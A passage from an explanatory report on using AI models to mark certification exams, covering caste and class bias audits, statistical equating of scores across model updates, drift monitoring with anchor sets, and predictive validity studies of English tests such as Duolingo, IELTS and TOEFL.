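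An AI marker could widen this gap without any information about class. Style accounts for about 0.17 of the gap's 0.67 points. If an AI gave style twice the weight that human markers did and content the same weight, the gap would grow to about 0.84. As with grammar slips, some of the weight on style is legitimate in an English exam but not in an exam on drug doses.

Humans gave these marks, so the study contains no direct evidence about AI marking. It was the closest result in an arXiv search for studies since 2025 that compared AI marking across levels of family income or parental education.

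### What a DIF study adds

A name-swap experiment uses answers that researchers have chosen and altered. A study of differential item functioning (DIF) uses real candidates' responses to the real questions, so it can detect problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a topic that only wealthier nurses know about. However, it needs a group label for every candidate and, like all DIF analyses, cannot detect a penalty that is present in every task.

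The labels a study records affect what it can explain. Suppose one question uses a term from English-language nursing textbooks. Among equally able nurses of any caste, 80% of those who trained in English answer correctly, compared with 60% of those who trained in Hindi. With the same proportions as before, 66% of Scheduled Caste nurses and 74% of the others answer correctly. A council that recorded only caste would find a gap of 8 percentage points that it could not explain. If it also recorded the language of training, it would find no gap between castes among nurses who trained in the same language.

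That would explain the gap but not justify it. If nurses don't need the term on the ward, the question is unfair to everyone who trained in Hindi and disproportionately harms Scheduled Caste nurses. If they do need it, the council should keep the question and tell the colleges that teach in Hindi what their graduates are missing.

For an Indian exam, the most useful labels would be the official caste category, the language of instruction, parents' education, the state, and whether the candidate grew up in a town or a village. For a home test, the council would add the type of device and connection. It could not analyse every combination. Gupta and colleagues described Indian students by eight characteristics, which can combine in 5,184 ways, and 10,000 candidates spread evenly across them would average fewer than two per combination. The council would have to choose a few comparisons in advance,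 or use a regression that estimates each characteristic's effect while holding the others constant.

India's entrance exams for public engineering colleges are an obvious place for a DIF study, because the colleges already need applicants' caste categories to allocate reserved places. Hanna and Linden cite research that found large differences in entrance scores between the caste groups entering these colleges. Unequal schooling could produce these differences, known as impact, on its own. A DIF study could show whether particular questions add to them.

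### Whether to collect the labels

The argument for collecting data on caste and class is that a certifier can't correct a fault it can't detect. Leaving the question off the form doesn't hide a candidate's background from a model, since GPT-4o could often infer gender and first language from an essay, so the omission may only hide it from the auditor. Guessing labels from surnames is a poor substitute because it understates the fault and classifies people without their consent.

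The same experiments also support the case against recording caste. Teachers in India marked scripts down when they knew the child's caste, so a record of caste is dangerous if it ever reaches a marker, an employer or the public. Candidates may reasonably fear this and refuse to answer or answer falsely. If those with most to fear are the most likely to refuse, the remaining data will be misleading, as may already be true of Duolingo's optional question about first language. Official categories may also mean little to candidates from other countries.

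The certifier can reduce the danger by having a separate body hold the caste labels, join them to the scores only after marking, and publish results only for large groups. It can also collect language of instruction, type of school and type of device instead of caste. These are less sensitive and often point more directly to a cause that the certifier can fix, but they can't show whether Scheduled Caste nurses lose marks for another reason the council hasn't thought of.

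The number of people who need to give their caste depends on which part of the exam is being audited. To check the AI marker, the council could pay 200 volunteers from each group to give their caste and class, and have examiners mark their notes with the names removed. That would estimate the marker's severity towards each group to within about 0.8 points, under the same assumptions as for language groups, and nobody else would have to disclose anything. Volunteers may differ from other candidates, but this matters less than it would for average scores because the check compares the AI's and examiners' marks for the same notes.

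Checking thousands of questions for DIF takes far more people, as it does for language groups, so the council would need labels from most candidates. It should ask for them only if it has committed to examining the results and withdrawing questions found to be unfair, since otherwise candidates would take the risk of disclosure for no benefit.

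## Comparing scores before and after a model update

The nursing council's checks on its AI marker, for both agreement with examiners and bias, apply only to the version it checked. Suppose the vendor replaces the model between the March and October exams. A hospital that recruits from both groups sees identical certificates and won't ask which version marked the handover notes. If the new version is stricter, some October candidates fail with English that would have passed in March, and if it is more lenient, the council registers nurses it meant to turn away.

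Test makers faced this problem long before AI, because they write new questions for each sitting and no two sets are equally hard. They handle it by *equating*, a statistical adjustment that makes scores from two versions of a test interchangeable. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) point out in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that a mistake in the adjustment can affect every candidate's score.

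### The conditions for equating

Moses (2025) lists six requirements in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a chapter of a standard reference book on educational measurement. A new AI marker can violate nearly all of them.

| Requirement | Meaning | How a new AI marker could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both versions measure the same competence | The new marker gives more weight to grammar and less to clear communication |
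| Same conditions | Instructions, timing and scoring procedures match | The scoring procedure is the thing that changed |
| Equal and high reliability | Scores from both versions are equally consistent, and very consistent | The new marker's marks vary more from run to run |
| Equity | No candidate has a reason to prefer one version | Weak candidates gain from a more erratic marker |
| Population invariance | The same adjustment is right for every group | The new marker is harsher on Korean speakers but not on German speakers |
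| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score | The marker can't break this, but the council can by choosing the wrong formula |

Moses notes that specialists treat these requirements as ideals that real tests never meet perfectly. A change of marker breaks the second requirement by definition, so the council has to find out how much that harms the others.

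Equity depends partly on reliability. Suppose two markers give the same average marks, but a nurse's scores vary around her true level with a standard deviation of 3 points under the old marker and 5 under the new one. A nurse whose true level is 57 has a 16% chance of reaching 60 with the old marker and a 27% chance with the new one. A nurse whose true level is 63 has an 84% chance with the old marker and a 73% chance with the new one. The two nurses would want different markers, and because the averages already match, the council can't fix this by adjusting them.

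Population invariance matters when the new marker's severity depends on who wrote the answer. If it takes 9 points off one language group and 3 off another of the same size, adding the average of 6 to everyone leaves the first group 3 points too low and the second 3 points too high. In *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, Dorans and Holland (2000) proposed measures of how much the right adjustment differs between groups. A large difference is a good reason to reject the new marker. Adjusting each group separately instead would give identical answers different marks depending on the writer's first language.

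According to *Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025), a teaching module, the inventors of equating meant it for minor differences in difficulty between versions of a test, not for large differences in difficulty, reliability or content.

### Linear equating, worked through

The council keeps an *anchor set*, a fixed set of answers that it reuses to compare markers. It has the old and new versions of the marker mark the same 200 handover notes. The old version's marks have a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 10, and the new version's have a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 12. Because the notes are identical, the difference can't come from the nurses. People who take two tests so that the tests can be compared may get tired or learn from the first one, but stored notes avoid both problems.

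Linear equating matches marks that are equally many standard deviations from their own mean. For a new mark x, the equivalent old mark is

$$y = \mu_{old} + \frac{\sigma_{old}}{\sigma_{new}}(x - \mu_{new}) = 64 + \frac{10}{12}(x - 58)$$

A nurse who gets 55 from the new marker is 3 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation, below its mean. A quarter of the old standard deviation is 2.5 points, so her mark on the old scale is 2.5 points below the old mean of 64, or 61.5. She passes, but would fail without the adjustment. The old pass mark of 60 corresponds to 53.2 from the new marker.

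If the October candidates write as well as the nurses in the anchor set and marks follow a bell curve, the old marker would pass 66 in every 100 of them. The new marker, without adjustment, would pass 43. Because of the update alone, 22 or 23 more nurses in every 100 would fail.

Simply adding the 6-point difference in means would help, but it ignores the wider spread of the new marks.

| New mark | With 6 points added | With linear equating |
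|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46 | 49 |
| 55 | 61 | 61.5 |
| 70 | 76 | 74 |
| 80 | 86 | 82.3 |

A statistician might instead use regression to predict the old mark from the new one, but that breaks the symmetry requirement. If the two sets of marks correlate at 0.85, regression turns a new mark of 40 into 51 on the old scale. Regression in the other direction then turns 51 into 45 rather than back into 40.

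Equating corrects the marks as a group, not each nurse's mark. If the old and new markers' scores had a correlation of 0.85, the markers would still reach different pass/fail decisions for 16 in every 100 nurses after equating. About 8 would pass only with the old marker and 8 only with the new one.

### Twelve essay markers and five version changes

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how far real AI markers differ in severity and how much an update changes them. Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Twelve models from four providers marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school exam, on its scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays from a 2012 automated marking competition. Each model marked each of its essays three times,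 and the study cost about $460.

On the Brazilian essays, every model's marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the models differed widely in severity. Their average marks ranged from 189 points below the human markers' for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 30 points above for Meta's Llama 3.3. On the English essays, two trained examiners differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33%.

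The study compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company. Severity changed in all five pairs by more than chance could explain.

| Change of model | Change in average mark (out of 1,000) | Agreement with human marks (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
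| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | No clear change |

Agreement changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not agreement. A certifier that tracked only kappa would probably have noticed a change, but it could not have told whether marks had gone up or down, or by how much. It also could not have guessed the direction from the company's record, because Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much more severe in the next.

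Human markers also drift, but apparently less. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports a cumulative effect of less than one point on tests whose scales span 432 to 582 points. The comparison is loose because that figure is for pupils' scores on a whole test, while Sunkavalli's figures are for single essays. The source is also a scoring company.

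The consequences were largest for pass-or-fail decisions. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 and looked at Nova Lite, a cheap model that marks severely. Compared with the human marks, it wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After Sunkavalli corrected its average error using 100 human-marked essays, wrong fails fell to 10% but wrong passes rose to 16%, so the total share of wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%. Linear equating gave the same result. Sunkavalli concluded that none of the models was fit to make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

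For a licence, the correction could even increase harm. The nursing council earlier judged a wrong pass to be nine times as bad as a wrong fail. By that measure, the harm per 100 essays would rise from 65 (56 wrong fails and 1 wrong pass) to 154 (10 wrong fails and 16 wrong passes). The uncorrected marker does less harm only because it fails almost everyone, which is unacceptable for a register. The council would need a more accurate marker or, if it could not get one, a higher pass mark.

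The human markers may account for part of the remaining 26%. The Brazilian marks came from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of marks for each essay and no information about who gave it. The English essays provide a fairer test because two trained examiners marked each one. In one set with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, judged by one examiner's marks, uncorrected models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, while the other examiner wrongly failed 4%.

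More anchor essays would not have solved the problem. Averaged over the models, the typical error was 191 points without a correction and 167, 162 and 160 points after corrections based on 10, 30 and 100 essays. Linear equating with 100 essays reduced it to 154. A more flexible method, which matches the whole distribution of marks, left an error of 178 because it overfitted the small sample. These corrections remove a marker's average error but not its errors on particular essays. Marking the same essay several times made the mark more stable but no more accurate.

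The right correction can also depend on the quality of the essay. On two of the four sets of English essays, all 11 models were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, while on another set the pattern was reversed. In a simulation for a doctoral dissertation, Michelle Boyer likewise found that changes in automated marking reduce the equivalence of scores most at the top and bottom of the scale.

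The wording of the instructions can also affect how severely a model marks. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking criteria, the ranking of the models by severity stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. A certifier should therefore treat a new prompt as a new marker, even if the model is the same.

### Changes that no adjustment can repair

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, November 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of judgement. Guo had 20 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, while human reviewers were still considering them. The models rated papers from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as a vote to accept.

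Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, voted to accept 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers. Opus 5.5, released in September, voted to accept 10% of the same papers. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject, and none moved the other way. Between two versions of Google's Gemini, the acceptance rate on 60 papers fell from 68% to 15%. When Guo ran the same version twice on a sample of 24 papers, at most 5 decisions changed. In 5 of the 11 steps from one generation to the next, the acceptance rate changed by at most 12 percentage points.

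Even when the prompt stated that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

The two versions agreed better on which papers were stronger. On a separate set of 57 papers, their rankings correlated at 0.73, although the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Guo then accepted the top 30% from each version. The verdicts now matched on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 for the raw ratings. Each version selected 17 papers, and about 12 were the same, so more than a quarter of the selections still depended on the version. A fixed pass rate would not suit a licence anyway, because the same share of candidates would pass whether they were strong or weak.

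To find the source of the shift, Guo removed the ratings from the reviews, leaving only the written critiques, and had both versions rate each other's critiques. Replacing the older critiques with the newer ones cut the share of accepted papers by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. The newer Opus listed far more faults, a median of 27 per paper against 12. The update had therefore changed which faults the model found as well as how strictly it converted a critique into a rating. If the council's new marker also listed more faults, the council's panel of nurses would need to judge whether the extra ones matter on a ward. Equating assumes that both versions measure the same competence and can't test that assumption.

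Peer review is noisy, and the human reviewers in Guo's study often disagreed with one another. Guo has registered tests of the models against the conference's final decisions, due on 16 December 2026.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) offer a useful way to classify such changes. They had older and newer versions of three openly available models score the same machine-learning research proposals, and each update caused a different scoring problem.

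| Kind of change | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The average moves but the order mostly holds | Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5 | Adjust the scores |
| The order changes | Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and 39% of the top 30% changed | Re-mark everything with one version, or keep the old one |
| The scores stop distinguishing | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new version |

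The third case would be easy to miss because Mistral still wrote comments specific to each proposal before giving nearly every proposal the same score. Even for Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line conversion accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed. It could correct Qwen's average but did little to correct individual scores.

Zhang and Yang propose that anyone replacing a model first audit about 200 markings on a fixed anchor set to identify the kind of change that has occurred. They chose the audit's thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried the audit on two new pairs of models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It correctly identified a mostly uniform change for the GPT models but underestimated its size. The newer model was 0.45 standard deviations more severe on 48 anchors, but 0.73 on the larger pool. The two versions' scores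 fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold for 33% of the larger pool, and calibration reduced this only to 19%.

### Pinning, anchors and monitoring

The simplest way to keep scores comparable is to keep using the same version of the model. This may sacrifice little accuracy, because an update doesn't necessarily improve marking. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested models that choose the better of two answers, and found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of one company's model.

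A certifier that rents a model online can't keep the same version indefinitely. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English parts of the study, when the provider restricted it as an old version. Some model names on the research platform could also switch to a different version without notice. The council could instead run an openly available model on its own computers, where no vendor can withdraw it. If it rents, it should have the old version mark a large anchor set while that version is still available, because equating the two versions requires marks from both. If the exam also lets candidates use an AI assistant, the council needs to re-estimate the AI floor for each new version of that assistant.

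The anchors need examiners' marks as well as the old model's. With only the old model's marks, the council could make the new marker match the old one but could not discover that the old one had been wrong. Small errors would also accumulate if the council linked each new version only to the one before. In the worked example, the average difference between the two markers has a standard error of about 0.45 points, which nine updates would triple to about 1.35 points. Linking every version to the same examiners' marks avoids this, though the council would have to replace some notes as ward practice changed and keep the rest secret.

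The way the council selects the anchors can make marking appear to drift. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) studies the common practice of re-marking old answers at a new sitting, and points out that the same problem arises when a revised scoring engine replaces an old one. Suppose a marker gives each note a 1 or a 2, with some random error, and gave 20% of notes a 1 in March. If the unchanged marker marks them all again, half of the 1s become 2s and an eighth of the 2s become 1s. For every 100 notes, 10 go up and 10 go down, so the average stays the same.

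Suppose the council picks 50 notes with each mark for its anchor set, to cover both levels equally. When the notes are re-marked, 25 go up and about 6 go down. The marker appears to have become more lenient, although it hasn't changed. Donoghue and Sgammato avoid this by taking notes with the same original mark and comparing their new marks with a second set of marks from the first sitting. The council could also choose its anchors by the examiners' marks and then have both AI versions give them new marks.

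Sunkavalli tested how many anchor essays, re-marked with both model versions, a monitor needs to detect a shift in scores. For four of the five shifts, 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detection. The smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100. On average, a correction based on 100 essays removed all of the largest fall, 133 points, but a single correction was typically off by about 7 points. Sunkavalli added these tests after registering the study, so their results are less secure than the main ones, and they covered only one online platform.

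The council has to compare the two versions on enough notes to detect the smallest shift in marks that would matter. Earlier, a marker that was 1.5 points too severe failed 6 nurses in every 100 whom the examiners would have passed. If the difference between the two versions' marks on the same note has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, the council needs about 140 notes for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point shift.

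Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. A weekly test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year, if the weeks are independent. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the usual practice of repeating such a test whenever a new result arrives, and it raised false alarms in 75% of cases in which nothing had changed. In Li's alternative, the monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each re-marked anchor that the marker has changed. If the marker hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the results are checked. In Li's experiments, this method detected a real change of model in all 60 runs.

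Fixed anchors also distinguish a change in the marker from a change in the candidates. If October's average drops by 6 points, the October nurses may have weaker English. Their English can't affect the marks on the old notes, though, so a fall in those marks must come from the marker.

### How existing tests handle changes

Duolingo changes its questions constantly, and each candidate sees a different set. According to Naismith and colleagues, a score of 120 means the same in every sitting because the company has estimated the difficulty of all the questions on one scale. Comparisons between scores are only as good as those estimates. *Analysis of the Scoring and Reliability for the Duolingo English Test*, a review published by Duolingo in 2021, describes how software at the time predicted the difficulty of new questions from their text, so the company did not need to try them out on people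 first. For reading passages, the predictions correlated at 0.76 with experts' judgements, and the company could correct them later using real answers. If the nursing council underestimated the difficulty of a new batch of questions by 0.3 standard deviations, a nurse who got only those questions would score up to 3 points too low. A safer method is to mix new questions with old ones of known difficulty and estimate the difficulty of the new ones from the same candidates' answers.

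The SAT, the American university admissions test, has a longer record of comparing different sets of questions. Moses traces the test's use of shared anchor questions to 1941. Since a 2016 redesign, the SAT has used randomly equivalent groups, in which candidates receive different versions more or less at random, so a difference in average scores comes from the versions rather than the people.

For larger updates, such as new tasks or scoring models, Duolingo uses field tests to set the new scale so that the distribution of scores stays in line with previous versions. Before the launch, it stops changing the core software and pauses marketing campaigns that might attract different kinds of candidates. Afterwards, staff compare average scores and their spread just before and after the update, and check how scores have changed for people who take the test twice. A dashboard continues to track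 scores and the mix of candidates.

These precautions are sensible, and the marketing pause is clever, but matching the distribution of scores is not enough. In the worked example, equating gave the new marks the same mean and standard deviation as the old ones, yet 16 nurses in every 100 got a different result. Repeat candidates could reveal such changes, but they choose to repeat, tend to be weaker than other candidates, and may have improved in between. Marking the same stored answers with both the old and new models would reveal the changes much more directly, but Naismith and colleagues don't include this in their steps for an update. They report that updates leave scores unchanged for the "vast majority" of candidates but don't say how large the changes are.

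Duolingo's scores are valid for two years, and the company commits to keeping all scores from that period comparable. Because the test's tasks can change during that time, a university may be comparing applicants who took noticeably different tests.

Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014), in *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, evaluated ETS's e-rater engine as a check on the stability of scores on the GRE writing test. If the engine stays the same, a change in the gap between its marks and those of human examiners can reveal a change in the examiners. A certifier loses this check if it updates the engine and changes its examiners at the same time.

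Texas marks its state school tests with software and sends the answers the software is least confident about to human markers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. This would help during an update, because the state keeps trained examiners who could take over if a new version failed its checks.

### What a certifier owes people marked by the old version

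The case is clearest when the update itself introduced the error. If the council used the severe new marker in October without adjusting the marker's scores, it should convert them to the old scale, register the nurses who now pass, and tell those nurses what happened. Under the 2014 *Standards*, certifiers should document material scoring errors and correct them where possible.

The council may also find, using a better marker, that the old one was too severe. If the examiners' marks on the anchors confirm this, the council should raise the March scores by the old marker's average error and pass those who then clear the cut score. Having the new marker re-mark every failed nurse and keeping the better result would lower the standard. If marks have a standard deviation of 3 points around a nurse's true level, a nurse whose true level is 57 has a 16% chance of passing a single marking and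 a 29% chance of passing at least one of two independent markings.

Deciding what to do is harder if the old marker was too lenient. Suppose it gave 3 points too many, so a nurse who passed with 61 should have scored 58. With a standard error of 3 points, there is still about a one-in-four chance that her true level is 60 or above. She has taken a job in good faith, and removing a working nurse does more damage to her and her ward than turning away a candidate. The council could offer nurses just above the old pass mark a free second test, and act on that result instead of the recalculated score.

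Sometimes scores can't be converted fairly because the new version ranks candidates differently. The council then has a new exam, even if it keeps the old name. It should set a new pass mark with expert judges, report scores on a visibly different scale, and tell hospitals not to compare them with the old ones. Certificates from the old exam would remain valid for what that exam measured.

All of these remedies require the candidates' original answers. A council that deletes them to protect privacy can't re-mark anything, and if the vendor has withdrawn the model, the council can't reproduce the old marks either. The council should store the answers securely for as long as a candidate can appeal or the certificate remains valid, and tell candidates so before the exam. An examiner can then judge an appeal even if the model that gave the mark no longer exists.

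## Follow-up studies of certified people

Equating can make October's scores mean the same as March's, but the council can't learn from it whether those scores are related to work on a ward. The extrapolation link of the validity argument holds only if nurses with higher scores use English better once they are registered. The direct way to check is to measure how well the nurses do after they start work and compare the results with their scores. Psychometricians call this predictive evidence and usually report it as a correlation between the scores and a later outcome, the criterion.

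### What gets in the way

Nurses who fail the exam never work on a ward, so the council can't observe how they would have performed there, even though the exam is meant to separate them from the nurses who pass.

The criterion is also imperfect. University grades depend on effort and subject knowledge as well as English, and ward supervisors differ in what they notice. Random errors in supervisors' ratings lower the correlation between those ratings and exam scores. If two supervisors' ratings of the same nurses correlate at 0.5 and their errors are random, a correlation of 0.20 between exam scores and one supervisor's ratings corresponds to 0.20/√0.5, or 0.28, with error-free ratings. Errors that the supervisors share with the exam, such as a prejudice against an accent, raise the correlation.

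Detecting a small correlation requires a large sample. The council would need about 190 nurses for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20, and about 780 for one of 0.10.

Follow-up studies are also slow. A nurse who sits the exam in January might start work in the summer. After a full year on the ward, and the time needed to collect and analyse the ratings, the results come at least two years after the exam.

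### Correcting for restricted range

Leaving out the people who failed shrinks the correlation, just as a narrower group of candidates lowers an AI marker's correlation with examiners. Statisticians call this range restriction. The usual correction, Thorndike's Case 2 formula, needs the observed correlation r and the ratio u between the spread of scores in the full pool and the spread among those admitted:

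$$r_c = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

Suppose scores correlate at 0.20 with ward ratings among registered nurses, and the standard deviation of scores is 6 among those nurses and 9 among all candidates. Then u is 9/6, or 1.5, and the corrected correlation is 0.30/√(1 + 0.04 × 1.25), or about 0.29.

Even a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only 8% of the variation in ratings, but it can imply a difference in risk that a licensing body would care about. If the council counts the worst tenth of performances as unsafe, and scores and ratings follow bell curves, about 15% of candidates one standard deviation below the exam average would be unsafe, compared with 5% of those one standard deviation above it.

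The formula assumes that one straight line describes the relationship for everyone, including people nobody has observed at work. If English matters a lot up to some level and very little beyond it, the passing nurses' results will understate how useful the exam is. Data from passing nurses alone can't show whether the relationship has this shape.

### Duolingo scores and grades in London

*Examining the predictive validity of the Duolingo English Test* (Isaacs, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is the largest independent follow-up of an AI-run test. It compares Duolingo scores with first-year grades for 1,881 students who entered University College London in autumn 2020. Among 1,389 postgraduates the correlation was 0.09, or 0.195 after correction for restricted range. Among 492 undergraduates it was −0.05, or −0.11 after correction.

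The correction increases the uncertainty as well as the estimate, so by the usual approximation the postgraduate figure could plausibly be anything from about 0.08 to 0.30. The figure also depends on who counts as part of the pool. Isaacs and colleagues used unpublished data from Duolingo, and their result implies that scores in the pool were about 2.2 times as spread out as the students' scores. Naismith and colleagues report a standard deviation of 21.6 for all Duolingo candidates in the year to June 2025, which would have given a corrected figure of 0.25.

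The negative undergraduate result is partly an effect of mixing subjects. Physical science and engineering students entered with an average score of 121 and earned an average grade of 70, while social science and humanities students entered with 132 and earned 65. Within each broad subject group, the correlation was weakly positive, between 0.07 and 0.12. Pooling the groups made it negative because the university requires less English in subjects that also award higher grades. A council that pooled intensive care nurses with nurses in quiet clinics could make the same mistake.

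Isaacs and colleagues also found that Duolingo entrants earned lower grades than other students. Among postgraduates whose scores corresponded to C1, an advanced level on the European scale, the averages were 65.8 for Duolingo, 68.1 for IELTS and 69.7 for TOEFL. The ranking was the same among Chinese postgraduates alone. Duolingo's published equivalences may have been too generous, so that a C1 score on its test required less English than one on the others. But the students chose their tests, some because test centres had closed, and may also have differed in ways unrelated to English. Duolingo has since revised its equivalences.

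It was also an odd year. The university taught almost entirely online and adopted a policy of not penalising students for the disruption.

### A second study, in Hawaiʻi

In *Relationships between English proficiency test scores and academic outcomes* (2025), Maggie McGehee and Daniel Isbell repeated the comparison at a less selective university after classes had returned to campus. They used records of 397 international students, 188 of whom had submitted test scores. The table shows their correlations beside the London ones, with the number of students in brackets. None of the correlations are corrected for range restriction.

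| Students | Duolingo | IELTS | TOEFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, postgraduates | 0.09 (1,389) | 0.18 (1,617) | 0.15 (248) |
| London, undergraduates | −0.05 (492) | −0.08 (1,033) | 0.05 (182) |
| Hawaiʻi, both levels | 0.12 (74) | 0.29 (44) | 0.21 (59) |

Duolingo's correlation of 0.195 with grades for London postgraduates is not directly comparable with the IELTS and TOEFL figures, because it was corrected and Isaacs and colleagues had no data to correct the other two. Before correction, Duolingo's correlation was about half that of IELTS. Part of the gap may arise because Chinese students made up a larger share of the Duolingo group. Duolingo scores were unrelated to grades among Chinese postgraduates, but the correlation was 0.21 among other postgraduates.

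The Hawaiʻi study usefully includes students whom a stricter university would have turned away, because the university admits some students with low scores on condition that they take a further placement test and, if necessary, English classes. Among these students, the correlation between test scores and grades was 0.40 for IELTS and 0.35 for TOEFL, but only 0.04 for Duolingo. The Duolingo group had 43 students, however, and the 95% confidence interval for its correlation ran from −0.27 to 0.33.

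McGehee and Isbell also counted students who received an academic warning, went on probation or withdrew. The shares were 18% for Duolingo, 13% for TOEFL, 7% for IELTS and 21% for students exempt from testing. None of these differences was statistically significant, and McGehee and Isbell saw no immediate red flag against accepting Duolingo scores. Duolingo went further and announced that its scores predict performance at a level comparable to TOEFL and IELTS. For all the Duolingo students in Hawaiʻi, the interval around 0.12 ran from −0.11 to 0.34, which is compatible with no relationship at all and with a stronger one than either rival usually shows. A study this small can't establish that the tests are equivalent. (Isbell has received funding from Duolingo, from ETS and from one of the owners of IELTS.)

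*Pandemic precipitousness*, a master's thesis from Calgary (Tabassum, 2023), reports more favourable results. Duolingo scores had correlations of 0.33 and 0.26 with grades in the first two terms, higher than those for IELTS or TOEFL, but only 75 of the students had entered with Duolingo scores.

### Duolingo's own studies

Naismith and colleagues compared students at four American universities, 541 of whom entered with Duolingo scores, 557 with IELTS and 448 with TOEFL. Average grades ranged from 3.48 to 3.72 out of 4 for the Duolingo group and were almost the same for the other two. The researchers conclude that Duolingo scores are "equally effective at predicting academic success".

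Equal average grades are useful evidence that the entry requirements for the three tests let in similar students, but they don't show whether a student who scores 140 does better than one who scores 120. The averages could be equal even if scores had no connection with grades. Duolingo's announcement of this research, which reports the same averages for a sample of "over 700", described the correlations as positive but gave no figures for them. In a later post, Duolingo acknowledged that the correlations for all three tests were low and put the usual figure for English tests at about 0.2.

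The manual also cites a study by Isbell and colleagues in which professors, staff and students rated how understandable and how ready for university test takers seemed. These ratings correlated with test scores at 0.74 or more. The figure is so much higher because the judges were rating the test takers' English, not their academic performance after a year at university. The study is good evidence that the scores largely match listeners' judgments, but it is closer to an agreement study than to a follow-up.

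### IELTS and TOEFL over ten semesters

The IELTS speaking test is a useful comparison for AI systems that certify competence because human examiners conduct and mark it. Khaled Barkaoui followed 6,481 undergraduates at a Canadian university for up to ten semesters, according to York University's *Study examines how English proficiency tests signal academic success*. IELTS scores were linked to first-semester grades and to how grades changed afterwards, while TOEFL scores were only weakly associated with either.

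York University describes the relationship as stronger in the social sciences and humanities, and as weaker or sometimes negative in fields such as business and economics. IELTS (2025), whose owners sell the test, lists business and economics among the fields where higher scores went with better first grades. The difference may arise because the university's account covers both tests while the company's covers only its own, but neither account includes a coefficient.

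The older tests, IELTS and TOEFL, also predict grades only weakly. McGehee and Isbell cite a 2022 meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.23. The Duolingo correlations are mostly lower, but the differences and the samples of comparable students are too small to show whether automated marking is the cause. Gui describes the link between English scores and academic results as "partial, local, and criterion-sensitive" even before students used AI in their work.

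### Why licensing exams seldom rest on prediction

Universities and testing specialists expect admissions tests to predict grades, but they don't expect similar predictions from licensing exams. Michael Kane explained why in *The Role of Licensure Tests*, an article about exams for lawyers in The Bar Examiner.

He considered three ways to judge whether someone is ready to practise. An examiner could watch candidates at work, but performance varies greatly from one case to the next. After three years of trying to develop a bedside exam, the American body that tests doctors found that two observers who saw the same candidate with different patients agreed no better than chance. A certifier could instead predict later performance. For lawyers, this would require a fair measure of the quality of their work across every kind of practice, which nobody has, and income and awards are not adequate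 substitutes. The certifier also couldn't check its predictions about those who failed. The third way, now standard, is to identify the skills critical to the job and test those.

*Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores* points out that patients' results reveal little about one doctor, because they depend on the whole team, the hospital and how ill the patients were. For teachers, the National Academies' *Testing Teacher Candidates* (2001) reports the measurement specialist Richard Jaeger's view that predictive evidence is "incongruent" with the claim made for a licence test, which is only that a person has the necessary knowledge.

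The exception has critics. Murphy (2015), in *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things*, argues that matching a selection test's content to the job has little if any bearing on how well it predicts performance. This matters to an employer choosing the best of 50 applicants. It matters less for a licence, which doesn't rank anyone, though the public still assumes that those who fail would be more dangerous than those who pass. When American psychology boards planned a second part to their licensing exam, Callahan, Bell and Davila objected that its value was unclear and that the boards had described only limited plans to validate it.

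The exception allows a certifier to support the extrapolation link by studying the job, but the certifier still has to support it. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, treat that link as particularly important in professional testing.

### Whether the exception survives an AI examiner

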